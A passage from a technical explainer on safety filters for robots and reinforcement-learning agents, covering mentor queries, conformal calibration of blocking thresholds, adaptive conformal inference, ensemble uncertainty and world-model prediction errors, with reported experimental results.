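In Rahtz and colleagues' experiment, the learned simulator was visibly unreliable. Imagined apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. The researchers couldn't use the simulator to check that the finished agent was safe. They also chose settings for the rating network by testing agents in the real environment, which they note wouldn't be possible in a real application. People can often see the simulator's faults and discard bad clips, and better video prediction would also help.

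A slow mentor is a bigger problem than an absent one, which is easy to notice. The theorems assume that the mentor answers before the agent acts, so a moving car would have to ask before it reached the unfamiliar state. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn from near misses, as people become more careful about food after serious food poisoning, but their theorems don't cover this.

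The distance measure is likely to fail first because its errors go unnoticed. If a dangerous state looks familiar, the agent doesn't ask the mentor, who never learns that there was a decision to make. Such errors are hard to avoid when the agent works from camera images. Even the small images in Rahtz and colleagues' experiment contain 20,736 numbers, far too many to treat as separate state variables, so the agent has to compress them. As in a world model, the compression may discard the information that shows the hazard.

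Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found this problem in CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. They then moved the coin and let the agent ask for help from a mentor, another agent trained on the new levels. When the agent asked because it was unsure what to do, it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

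Asking for help improved the results, but asking at random times worked better than using any of the five measures of the agent's doubt to decide when to ask. Random timing also worked about as well as an anomaly detector that compared either the images or the agent's internal representations of them with its training data.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained separate networks on the new levels to decide when to ask for help. A network that received the images asked on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A network that received the agent's internal description asked on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin and 13.4 percent without it. They conclude that the agent's internal description doesn't represent the coin. This is only one game, and missing a coin is harmless, but an agent that failed to represent pedestrians in the same way would have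 no basis for asking for help when it encountered one.

A stricter familiarity threshold can't help if the state description omits the hazard, because two states that differ only in the hazard are then at distance zero.

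## Setting the blocking threshold with conformal prediction

Most designers of learned filters choose the blocking threshold by hand. Conformal prediction calculates the threshold from recorded unsafe cases, so that the miss rate on similar new cases stays below a chosen level. The method works with any score and requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

### Why ranks are enough

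Suppose a car's filter estimates how much room would be left if the car carried out an action and then braked. Engineers have recorded nine unsafe actions, and the filter's estimates for them were −1.0, −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.1 metres. A perfect filter would have given all nine a negative estimate.

Now the car proposes a tenth unsafe action. The method assumes that the ten cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. The new action's estimate is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the ten, from lowest to highest. If the filter refuses every action with an estimate of 1.4 metres or less, it has a 2 in 10 chance of missing the new one, because it does so only if the new estimate is among the two highest.

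In general, with *N* unsafe examples and a target miss rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest estimate, where

*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The filter catches a new unsafe case with probability at least *k*/(*N* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, prove that the result also holds when scores tie. A tie can only help, because the filter refuses an action whose estimate equals the threshold.

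This guarantee covers misses but not false alarms. Random scores would satisfy it, but a filter that used them to catch 80 percent of unsafe actions would also refuse about 80 percent of safe ones. Kim and colleagues set the thresholds for their opaque-bottle robot this way, using 50 recorded spills and a target miss rate of 12 percent. In 50 new trials with rice in the bottle, the camera-only filter and the filter with a touch sensor each missed 7 spills, close to the target. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter refused 82 percent of harmless pours, while the filter with a touch sensor refused 40 percent.

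Engineers can also calibrate on safe runs, which limits false alarms rather than missed failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this with the highest anomaly score in each normal run. This approach needs no failure examples, but it puts no limit on the miss rate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that such methods calibrate on whole runs because successive steps within a run are correlated, so they don't count as separate examples.

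### How many unsafe examples a promise takes

The rule can't guarantee an arbitrarily low miss rate, because *k* can't exceed *N*. With 25 unsafe examples, the strictest threshold is the highest recorded estimate, and the next unsafe case still has a 1 in 26 chance of scoring higher. The guaranteed miss rate therefore can't go below about 4 percent unless the filter refuses everything. Guaranteeing 1 percent takes at least 99 examples, and 0.1 percent takes 999. For a real catastrophe, most of these examples would have to come from simulators, near misses or human judgement, and the guarantee would apply only to cases like those.

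The 1 in 26 miss rate is also an average over all the sets of 25 examples the engineers might have collected, but they deploy a filter calibrated on only one set. If the examples are independent, there is a 7 percent chance (0.9<sup>25</sup>) that all 25 came from the 90 percent of unsafe cases with the lowest estimates. The true miss rate would then be above 10 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the miss rate is below 4 percent, the engineers would need 74 examples.

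### A warning system built from a few stop signals

Feldman and colleagues designed their warning system for robots with few recorded failures. A person watches the robot's runs, often in simulation, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The state at that moment is an error state. In later runs, the system warns whenever the robot comes within a distance *r* of any error state.

Calibration normally requires examples that were not used to build the classifier. Feldman and colleagues avoid setting any aside by measuring the distance from each error state to the nearest other error state. They set *r* to the *k*-th smallest of these distances.

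Suppose a person stopped a car at 2.0, 2.5, 3.1 and 6.0 metres from a wall. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 2.9 metres. For a target miss rate of 40 percent, *k* is 3 and *r* is 0.6 metres, so the system warns when the car is 1.4 to 3.7 metres or 5.4 to 6.6 metres from the wall. A target of 20 percent, the lowest possible with four examples, raises *r* to 2.9 metres.

This works because the rank argument applies to the nearest-neighbour distances of all *N* + 1 error states, the *N* old ones and the new one. Adding the new state can only shorten the old states' distances, so the *r* calculated without it is never too small.

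The score can also subtract the distance to the nearest known safe state, which keeps the guarantee and reduces false alarms. With 25 failures from a simulated quadcopter, this version separated safe from unsafe flights about as well as the best standard classifier tested.

Although the system checks every state, the guarantee holds for whole runs. If a run reaches an error state without any warning, the system must have missed the error state itself, and the probability of such a miss is at most α. With α at 5 percent, a robot that fails in 20 percent of runs would therefore fail without warning in at most 1 percent of runs. But a warning at the error state counts as a success. If the overseer would have stopped the car 2.5 metres from the wall, the warning may not come until the car is that close. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the overseer can stop runs early, or mark a state several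 steps before the failure.

The researchers tested the system on a neural network that flies a quadcopter through a gate using camera images. One of them watched 200 flights in a photorealistic simulator and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. The system compressed each image to 400 numbers before measuring distances. Over 20 random splits of the flights, each with 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights for calibration, the average miss rate stayed below the target with all four compression methods. The two simple statistical methods gave fewer false alarms than the neural network trained on the same flights or the large pretrained image model. The test flights came from the same 200 as the calibration flights, so the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how the system performs in new conditions.

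Next, they let the warnings trigger a backup policy, which steers the quadcopter towards a recorded safe flight. The system checks the states the quadcopter plans to visit, so the backup can start early. The researcher reviewed 100 simulated flights through a room and stopped 52, for example because the quadcopter flew through a ladder or too low over a table. They then flew a real quadcopter 30 times, five on each of six routes. It flew higher over the table and stayed out of the ladder. Its danger score stayed below the threshold with a few exceptions. They had chosen α to bring failures to about 5 percent, but 30 flights are too few to check such a rate.

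Another simulation tested what happens when the examples don't match later conditions. The quadcopter could hit pillars on two sides of a room, and the target miss rate was 5 percent. When all the examples came from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as more flights started on the other, but it stayed near 5 percent when a quarter of the examples came from that other side.

Even when conditions match, the guarantee applies only to the average miss rate over all unsafe cases. If nine in ten dangers are walls and one in ten is a pedestrian, a filter that catches every wall but misses half the pedestrians has an overall miss rate of 5 percent. In practice, one filter met its 2 percent bound overall but accepted 15 percent of one kind of hazard.

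### Keeping clear of moving obstacles

A robot among other moving agents has to avoid places they might go. In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) trained a neural network to predict the agents' paths and used conformal prediction to put a circle around each predicted position. They calculated the radius from the prediction errors in recorded runs. They trained a second network, the filter, to follow the task policy's path as closely as possible while staying outside the circles.

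The whole path has to be safe, so they divided the permitted error of 1 percent among the 80 steps of a typical run, which leaves 1 in 8,000 for each step. The rank rule then requires at least 7,999 calibration runs. They collected 1,000, which is enough if the 1 percent is divided among the seven steps that the filter looks ahead, but not enough to cover the whole run.

In 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents, the filter cut collisions from 49 to 10 and timeouts from 14 to 8, while the average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds. With circles calculated from a bell-shaped distribution of errors, the robot took 10 seconds to reach the goal. The collision rate of 1 percent matches the target, but the proof doesn't strictly apply because the filter network learned to avoid the circles only approximately. The proof also assumes that the other agents don't react to the robot.

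### A threshold that adapts during use

A threshold that engineers calibrate once can't respond when conditions change. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its caution after every prediction:

α<sub>*t*+1</sub> = α<sub>*t*</sub> + λ(α − err<sub>*t*</sub>).

Here α is the target error rate, α<sub>*t*</sub> is the rate used at step *t*, and λ is the size of the adjustment. The error err<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the outcome fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers α<sub>*t*</sub> by 0.04, which widens the next range, and a correct prediction raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one prediction in five is wrong.

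This works without exchangeability. Once α<sub>*t*</sub> falls to zero, the range includes every possible outcome, so α<sub>*t*</sub> has to rise again. If α<sub>*t*</sub> starts at 0.2, the number of errors in *T* steps can therefore exceed 0.2*T* by at most five.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, used this rule in ACoFi, a filter that moves its own switching threshold. Like LatentSafe, ACoFi has a safety critic that works on a world model's latents. After each step, it uses the new observation to recalculate what the critic's score should have been, and records by how much the critic was too optimistic. Let *q* be the amount that a share α<sub>*t*</sub> of these past errors exceed. The task policy's action *a* passes if

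*Q*(*z*, *a*) > *q* + γ*m* + (1 − γ)ℓ(*z*),

where *Q* is the critic's score, *m* the required safety margin, γ the discount factor and ℓ(*z*) the present failure margin. When the critic has been too optimistic too often, *q* rises and the backup policy takes over sooner. If α<sub>*t*</sub> gets close to zero, the backup takes over whatever the score.

In the long run, the agent takes a task action and the next score is below *m* on at most a fraction α of steps. This limits errors in the critic's score, not actual harm, so it gives no protection if the world model is wrong.

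Huriot and colleagues first tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. They trained the critic at constant speed with exact steering, then added random disturbances. The table gives averages per run of about 600 steps. A step counts as unsafe when the critic's value falls below the margin of 0.1.

| Disturbance | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, ACoFi |
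|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold in every condition, and the car always reached its goals. But ACoFi also used the backup more, and the researchers tested only one fixed threshold, so a stricter one might have done as well. The guarantee provided little assurance here because they set α to 20 percent, while only about 3 percent of steps were unsafe even without a filter.

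In a harder task with movable obstacles, the average number of unsafe steps per 1,000 was 287 without a filter and 140 with a fixed threshold. ACoFi reduced it to 54 with α at 50 percent and to 20 with α at 10 percent, while using the backup about as often as the fixed threshold did. This is better evidence that moving the threshold helps. However, the car reached far fewer goals with either filter, falling from 5.9 per run without one to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 to 1.3 with ACoFi. In both tasks, unsafe steps are those the filter's own critic scored as unsafe, not collisions in the simulator.

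A limit on the long-run frequency of errors also allows them to cluster. With the settings above, 80 correct predictions in a row raise α<sub>*t*</sub> from 0.2 to 1. Up to 25 errors in a row could then follow before α<sub>*t*</sub> returned to zero. At ten decisions a second, that is 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 10 metres per second travels 25 metres.

The rule also adjusts by the same amount after a near miss as after a disaster. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) call this "severity-blindness" in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*. They replace the error with err<sub>*t*</sub>(1 + β*c*<sub>*t*</sub>), where *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is the harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and β sets its weight. With β = 10, the worst possible harm would lower α<sub>*t*</sub> by 0.54 instead of 0.04. They prove that in the long run, violations occur in at most a share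 α of steps and the average harm is at most α/β, provided the controller can always find an action that passes its check.

In a simulated task where a car must climb a hill, with α set to 10 percent, this reduced violations from 6.0 to 1.5 percent of steps and average harm by nearly four fifths, but task performance was slightly worse. The correction still comes after the harm, so it can't prevent the first catastrophe.

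### Interventions change the cases

Once a filter starts to intervene, the system visits different states from those in the calibration data, so exchangeability no longer holds. Feldman and colleagues showed this with a simulated quadcopter that crashed in 52 percent of flights. They calibrated the warning system on 25 crashes with a target miss rate of 10 percent, then made the flagged region off limits to the flight planner. The quadcopter still crashed in 32 percent of flights, often at the corners of obstacles. All these crashes happened outside the flagged region, so the system did not warn of any of them.

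With the backup policy described above, the crash rate was 14 percent. The original planner flies unchanged until the first warning, so the calibration stays valid up to that point. After that, the outcome depends on the backup. If the backup never failed, about 5 percent of flights would still crash, because the system misses 10 percent of crashes. Over 20 repetitions with new data, the average came close to the corresponding figure.

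People who react to a robot cause the same problem. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a pedestrian who moves away from a car. The car's plan depends on the size of the safety circle around the pedestrian's predicted position, but the right size depends on how the pedestrian moves, which depends on the car's plan. The circle was supposed to contain the pedestrian throughout 90 percent of runs, but a circle calibrated only once did so in almost none. Recalibrating after every change of plan also failed in the early rounds, because each new circle was calibrated for the previous plan.

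Their solution is to enlarge the circle before the plan changes:

new radius = calibrated radius + β × (change in the car's plan),

where β limits how strongly the pedestrian can respond. If a change of 1 metre per second in the car's planned velocity can shift the pedestrian by at most half a metre, a change of 0.2 metres per second adds 10 centimetres. This kept the pedestrian inside the circle at the target rate throughout. It requires a known β, a first plan that is already safe, and new runs after every update, 1,000 in this experiment. A reinforcement learning agent may update its policy thousands of times during training.

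## Detecting when the filter's own predictions are unreliable

Calibration limits missed catastrophes only in situations similar to the recorded ones. In an unfamiliar situation, the filter's forecast often looks normal even if it is wrong, so the filter needs another signal that the forecast may be unreliable.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must stay out of two areas. The world model's training recordings never showed the car inside one of them. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped out to a safe place, because the prediction went back to the kind of scene the model had trained on.

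A filter that relies on this prediction accepts the drive as harmless. The backup policy trains on the model's predictions, and Seo and Bajcsy warn that it can learn to exploit such errors. In this example, it would learn to use the jump as an escape route. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) notes that even world models with striking visual quality make such errors in unfamiliar conditions.

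### Disagreement between several predictors

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. A single neural network is a poor guide to it because it tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, as the survey *World Models* (2026) points out. The usual remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting values. Training makes their answers converge where data is plentiful, but they tend to differ where there is none, so disagreement can indicate epistemic uncertainty.

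Suppose five networks, all trained on dry roads but not icy ones, predict how far a car moving at 10 metres per second travels before it stops. They all predict about 10 metres for a dry road, but they might predict 11, 14, 19, 30 and 42 metres for an icy one.

Ordinary randomness can look similar. On gravel, the stopping distance varies from one attempt to the next, however much data the networks have. A filter that treated this variation as ignorance would keep refusing to drive on gravel. Seo and colleagues therefore have each network predict both an average outcome and a spread around it. Their filter, UNISafe, calculates epistemic uncertainty as

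*u* = *H*(all predictions combined) − average of *H*(each prediction),

where *H*, the entropy, measures how spread out a prediction is. Suppose two networks predict stopping distances of 10 and 12 metres. If each expects a typical variation of half a metre, their predictions hardly overlap and *u* is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each expects a variation of 4 metres, the same difference between them means little, and *u* is only 0.03.

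UNISafe calculates *u* for the current latent and the proposed action together. Checking only the predicted outcome would fail for the car that jumps to safety, because the predicted scene looks familiar.

The ensemble consists of five or ten small networks that learn to predict the world model's next latent. Training several complete world models would be slow, and Seo and colleagues found that it gave less reliable estimates. They acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's true uncertainty.

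### Unfamiliar states as failures

An alarm that sounds only when the robot enters an unfamiliar state may come too late to turn back. UNISafe deals with this by adding unfamiliar states to the failure set. It replaces LatentSafe's learned failure margin ℓ(*z*) with

min{ℓ(*z*), κ(ε − *u*)},

where *u* is the uncertainty of the step that led to latent *z*, ε is the highest uncertainty allowed, and κ is a positive scaling factor. If ℓ(*z*) is 0.8, ε is 0.5, *u* is 0.9 and κ is 1, the new margin is −0.4. The state counts as a failure although the predicted scene looks harmless.

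The safety critic and backup policy then train as in LatentSafe. The critic learns to give a negative value to any state from which the robot can no longer avoid both harm and unfamiliar states, and the backup policy learns to steer the robot away before it reaches such a state.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal calibration on ordinary recorded runs. In the car tests, at least 95 percent of steps should stay below ε in at least 95 percent of similar runs. Like calibration on safe runs, this limits false alarms but not missed detections.

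If even the backup policy's action has an uncertainty above ε, UNISafe halts the robot and asks for human help. In a test with the block-stacking game Jenga, the filter kept working when one block changed colour but halted the robot when the scene looked very different from the training images.

### Tests with a car, blocks and a Jenga tower

In one car test, the 1,000 training runs never entered the failure set. The researchers compared several ways to detect unfamiliar steps, each with a threshold calibrated on the same data.

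| Measure of unfamiliarity | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, randomness removed (UNISafe) | 5% | 7% | 97% |
| Ensemble, randomness not removed | 3% | 11% | 94% |
| Rarity of the latent and action | 12% | 2% | 77% |
| Rarity of the latent alone | 44% | 1% | 64% |

The miss and false-alarm rates are shares of misclassified states. Including the action made a much larger difference than removing randomness, which had only a small effect here because the car's motion was largely predictable.

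In another test, the training data consisted of 1,000 runs by an expert that avoided the unsafe set and 50 random runs, some of which hit an obstacle. LatentSafe missed 30 percent of unsafe states, and UNISafe missed 5 percent. From 181 difficult starting positions, the backup policy kept the car safe 63 percent of the time with LatentSafe and 82 percent with UNISafe. Across all safe starting positions, the two were about equal, at 98 and 97 percent. With 500 random runs in the training data, the two filters classified states equally well, so the uncertainty estimate helped mainly when data on unsafe states was scarce.

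The car test also needed a manual exception. Driving out of the image was safe but unfamiliar, so the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. Without the exception, the filter would have treated a successful escape as a failure.

In the block-plucking task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

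| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Unfinished | Steps with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, randomness not removed | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but intervened about five times as often as LatentSafe. The version that didn't remove randomness failed slightly less often, but it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Contact between blocks is hard to predict precisely, so distinguishing ignorance from randomness had a clear practical effect here.

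The researchers then switched to a task policy that imitated demonstrations. It failed in 44 percent of runs without a filter, 51 percent with LatentSafe and 15 percent with UNISafe, though 28 percent of the UNISafe runs were unfinished. A filter that relies on an unreliable world model can therefore lead to more failures than using no filter.

They also trained a task policy with a penalty for uncertain actions but no filter, and it failed in 63 percent of runs. Adding UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 26 percent. As in the Atari experiments, penalizing actions worked poorly compared with blocking them.

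In the physical test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower. The world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which showed failures. The researchers replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82 percent of replays with LatentSafe and in 8 percent with UNISafe, even though they had given LatentSafe a stricter threshold. However, the tower always had the same arrangement of blocks, and Seo and colleagues note that the filter couldn't reliably handle a very different one.

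### A critic that estimates its own uncertainty

Running an ensemble takes time, which matters when a robot must check every action. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) instead trained a single safety critic to estimate both an action's risk and how much evidence supports that estimate.

For each state and action, the critic outputs four numbers, *m*, ν, α and β. A standard function converts *m* into a risk between 0 and 1. The epistemic uncertainty is

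β / (ν(α − 1)).

The number ν works roughly like a count of relevant examples. With α = 3 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.05 if ν is 10 and 0.5 if ν is 1. In a task where a physical arm inserts a USB connector, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. The filter would therefore accept an action with an estimated risk of 0.2 if ν were 10 but refuse it if ν were 1.

The formula does not ensure that ν reflects real experience, so training adds a penalty equal to the size of the critic's error multiplied by 2ν + α. This makes the penalty for the same error larger when the critic has assigned strong evidence to its estimate. In a test on the USB task, the uncertainty for a region where failures occur fell as the training data grew from 20 to 200 recordings.

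SEVI's recovery policy learned from people who steered the robot away from near-failures. The researchers ran three online training sessions per method on the physical robot, each lasting three hours.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 56 | 71% |
| SQRL's critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

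All three filters used the same recovery policy, so the drop from 32 to 15 is good evidence that the uncertainty estimate helped. The benefit was smaller in a simulated task where a robot carries a nut to a peg, with unsafe events falling from 360 to 310.

Shithil and Liu also tested the critic with unfamiliar objects in view and cables in new positions. It missed 43 percent of unsafe USB runs and raised false alarms in 9 percent of safe ones, compared with 57 and 15 percent for an ensemble. It took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, while the ensemble took 8.2. Across all three tasks, it was usually better than the alternatives but still far from reliable, missing between 27 and 52 percent of unsafe runs in unfamiliar conditions.

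### When disagreement falls as errors grow

Disagreement within an ensemble can also fall as its predictions get worse. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model that UNISafe uses, in four simulated tasks such as making a two-legged figure run. They predicted 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, carried out the same actions in the simulator, and compared the predicted body positions with the simulated ones. They measured disagreement among five additional networks.

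When predictions started from unfamiliar states, the networks' disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in the body positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the predictions drifting towards situations common in the training data, where the networks agree. The model also overestimated future rewards, probably because successful behaviour was common in the data. A safety critic that learns from such predictions might overestimate safety in the same way, although Berger and colleagues didn't test a filter.

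Their evidence for the drift itself comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of the latents, which they describe as qualitative. The problem concerns long predictions, since the errors stayed small or shrank when real observations updated the model at every step. UNISafe is partly protected during training because its critic learns from the worst margin along a predicted run. One very uncertain step therefore still counts after the prediction returns to familiar states, but many small errors that each stay below the threshold do not.

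Another remedy is to track how doubt accumulates over the steps of a prediction. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the world model estimates how much evidence supports each predicted step and multiplies the resulting trust values together. If every step has a trust of 0.9, a ten-step prediction has a trust of 0.35. In one demonstration, this method raised an alarm before each of 20 falls, while the spread of the model's predictions gave no warning before any.

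A single-step prediction can also fail if the world changes without looking different. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested three predictors in a simulation where a robot pushes a block. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose 2.8-fold, but disagreement fell by 23 percent. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement by 13 percent.

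To find out why, Khan and Šiljak removed all signs of motion from the images the predictors received. The predictions hardly changed, so the predictors were making little use of the block's earlier motion. In training, the block had moved only while the robot touched it, so the current image and action were almost enough to predict what came next. On the slippery floor the block kept sliding, and all the predictors missed the same evidence of its motion. Khan and Šiljak therefore don't expect a more varied ensemble to solve the problem. Their predictors had much less training than the published model, but that model made little use of the motion either.

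### Comparing predictions with what happens

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal found the same weakness in UNISafe. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi also failed. It adjusts its threshold when the critic's scores prove too optimistic, but the critic had learned from the same wrong model and its scores remained consistent with each other.

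Their own filter measures the world model's error directly. After each step, it compares the latent that the model predicted with the latent that the encoder infers from the new camera image:

*e* = ‖*z*<sub>observed</sub> − *z*<sub>predicted</sub>‖.

The filter draws a ball around the predicted next latent, using adaptive conformal inference to set the radius from recent prediction errors. It then searches the ball for the latent with the lowest safety value, and the backup policy takes over if that value is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the predicted latent has a value of 0.4. While predictions are accurate, the ball is small and its lowest value might be 0.35, so the action passes. After several large errors, the ball is larger and might include a latent with a value of 0.05, so the filter blocks the same action.

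A maximum radius, calibrated on recorded runs, keeps the search from including physically unrealistic situations. The filter starts at this maximum because it has no recent errors to learn from. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal next tested a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to that of the other methods. They then created mismatches by changing the time between the model's steps or delaying its camera images. Their filter now had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures. UNISafe often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled because disagreement, which had been too low for the car, was too high in this task.

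A physical arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

- **Normal throws:** all four filters rescued a significant number of the failed throws.
- **Sudden, forceful throws:** LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many.
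- **Camera images delayed by two thirds of a second:** the new filter still rescued many throws, and the best of the others rescued half as many.

The delayed images looked normal, which may be why UNISafe responded too weakly. The runs replayed recorded actions that didn't adapt after an intervention, so they don't show how well a task policy would continue afterwards. With the search, each decision took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, but this was fast enough for the arm.

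Cao and Bansal prove a loose limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their settings for the simulated arm, the error could exceed the radius on up to 47 percent of the steps in a 100-step run and still satisfy the guarantee, which holds for 95 percent of runs. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the backup policy intervenes. The limit applies to prediction errors rather than accidents, and Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

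They also acknowledge that the filter becomes more cautious only after a prediction error has appeared. A car that holds its speed on ice moves just as it would on a dry road, so no error appears until it brakes. If it first brakes 10.5 metres from the wall, when it needs 100 metres to stop on the ice, it hits the wall at about 9.5 metres per second. An ensemble could give an earlier warning, but only if the ice looks different from its training data.

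## Kinds of catastrophe nobody labelled

When a car skids on ice and crashes, the collision is the harm its filter is meant to prevent. Other harms are missing from a filter's definition of failure. For example, a classifier trained on images of collisions and spills can only label scenes "failure" or "safe", and nothing in its training teaches it to label a fire as a failure.

### A jug, a tea towel and smoke

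A kitchen robot with such a classifier might pick up a blue jug of water when its training recordings showed only white jugs. A spill from the blue jug would be a new instance of a labelled kind of harm, so the robot's safety depends on how well the classifier generalises. A novelty detector that ignores colour would not help, and one that reacts to colour would stop a task that the classifier could have judged correctly. If the jug looked so strange that the classifier failed, the situation would be unfamiliar.

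Suppose the robot lays a tea towel on the hob while the burners are off. The recordings show this hundreds of times, but the people who labelled them were looking only for collisions and spills, so they didn't label the fire risk. Later someone lights a burner and the towel catches fire. A novelty detector can't help, because nothing about the scene is new, and more recordings of towels on hobs would make it look even more normal. *EARBench* (2024), a test of robot planners, describes a similar case in which an instruction could damage a microwave or start a fire.

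Finally, a battery on the worktop might begin to smoke. No recording contains anything like smoke, so the situation is unfamiliar, and a filter that treats uncertainty as failure, such as UNISafe, may stop the robot. Novelty detection can help here, although it might also stop the robot for something unfamiliar but harmless, such as a bunch of balloons.

To catch the tea towel, someone or something has to supply the missing knowledge that cloth on a hob is dangerous.

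### Showing the filter a picture

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let a user add a constraint after training by giving the filter an image of what to avoid. Their filter works in the latent space of a world model, as LatentSafe does, but it replaces the failure classifier with a measure of similarity to the user's image:

ℓ(*z*; *z*<sub>c</sub>) = −sim(*P*(*z*), *P*(*z*<sub>c</sub>)).

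Here *z* is the latent of the current situation and *z*<sub>c</sub> is the latent of the user's image. Cosine similarity, written sim, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A situation counts as a failure if ℓ is at or below a threshold δ.

The failure projector, *P*, is a small network that keeps only the features of a latent that matter for the comparison. If the user wants a car to stay out of an area, for example, the car's heading doesn't matter. The researchers trained *P* on pairs of images with known positions, so that the similarity is high when the positions are close and falls as they move apart.

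The threshold comes from conformal calibration on pairs of images that count as the same failure. A lower target miss rate makes the filter treat less similar situations as failures too.

The safety critic and backup policy train on imagined runs, each with a randomly chosen training image as the thing to avoid, so they can handle a new image without retraining. The calibration guarantee covers only the similarity measure, but Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the critic's value and assume that the critic's errors are small.

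The first test of the method was on a simulated car, with 50 different images marking areas the car had to avoid. The table compares the method with filters for one fixed area.

| Filter | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Backup kept the car safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One area, failure classifier | 4.1% | 2.9% | 91% |
| One area, similarity | 8.0% | 2.8% | 90% |
| Any area, similarity (AnySafe) | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92% |
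| Any area, similarity without projector | 48.0% | 0.9% | 84% |

Replacing the classifier with a similarity measure roughly doubled the miss rate, but extending the filter from one area to any area barely raised it further. The projector was essential, but projected latents couldn't replace the full ones. When the critic and backup policy received only projected latents, the backup kept the car safe in only 50 percent of runs, because the projection had discarded the heading they needed to plan an escape.

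In a physical test, a person steered a robot arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush, and an image showed where the chocolates must not go. The researchers replayed 30 sweeps towards forbidden regions. With AnySafe, the chocolates were too close to the forbidden position in less than 2 percent of recorded states. Three LatentSafe filters, each trained for one region, did worse. When the image showed a forbidden position between two of those regions, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the three LatentSafe filters did.

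All these constraints concerned objects in the wrong place. The researchers needed position labels for 300 recordings to train the projector, and they assume that the world model was trained on the constraint image. A photograph of a fire would therefore be of little use to the chocolate-sweeping robot. The method suits the tea towel better, since that scene was already in the world model's training data, but a user still has to think of the danger and supply the image.

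### Putting the constraint into words

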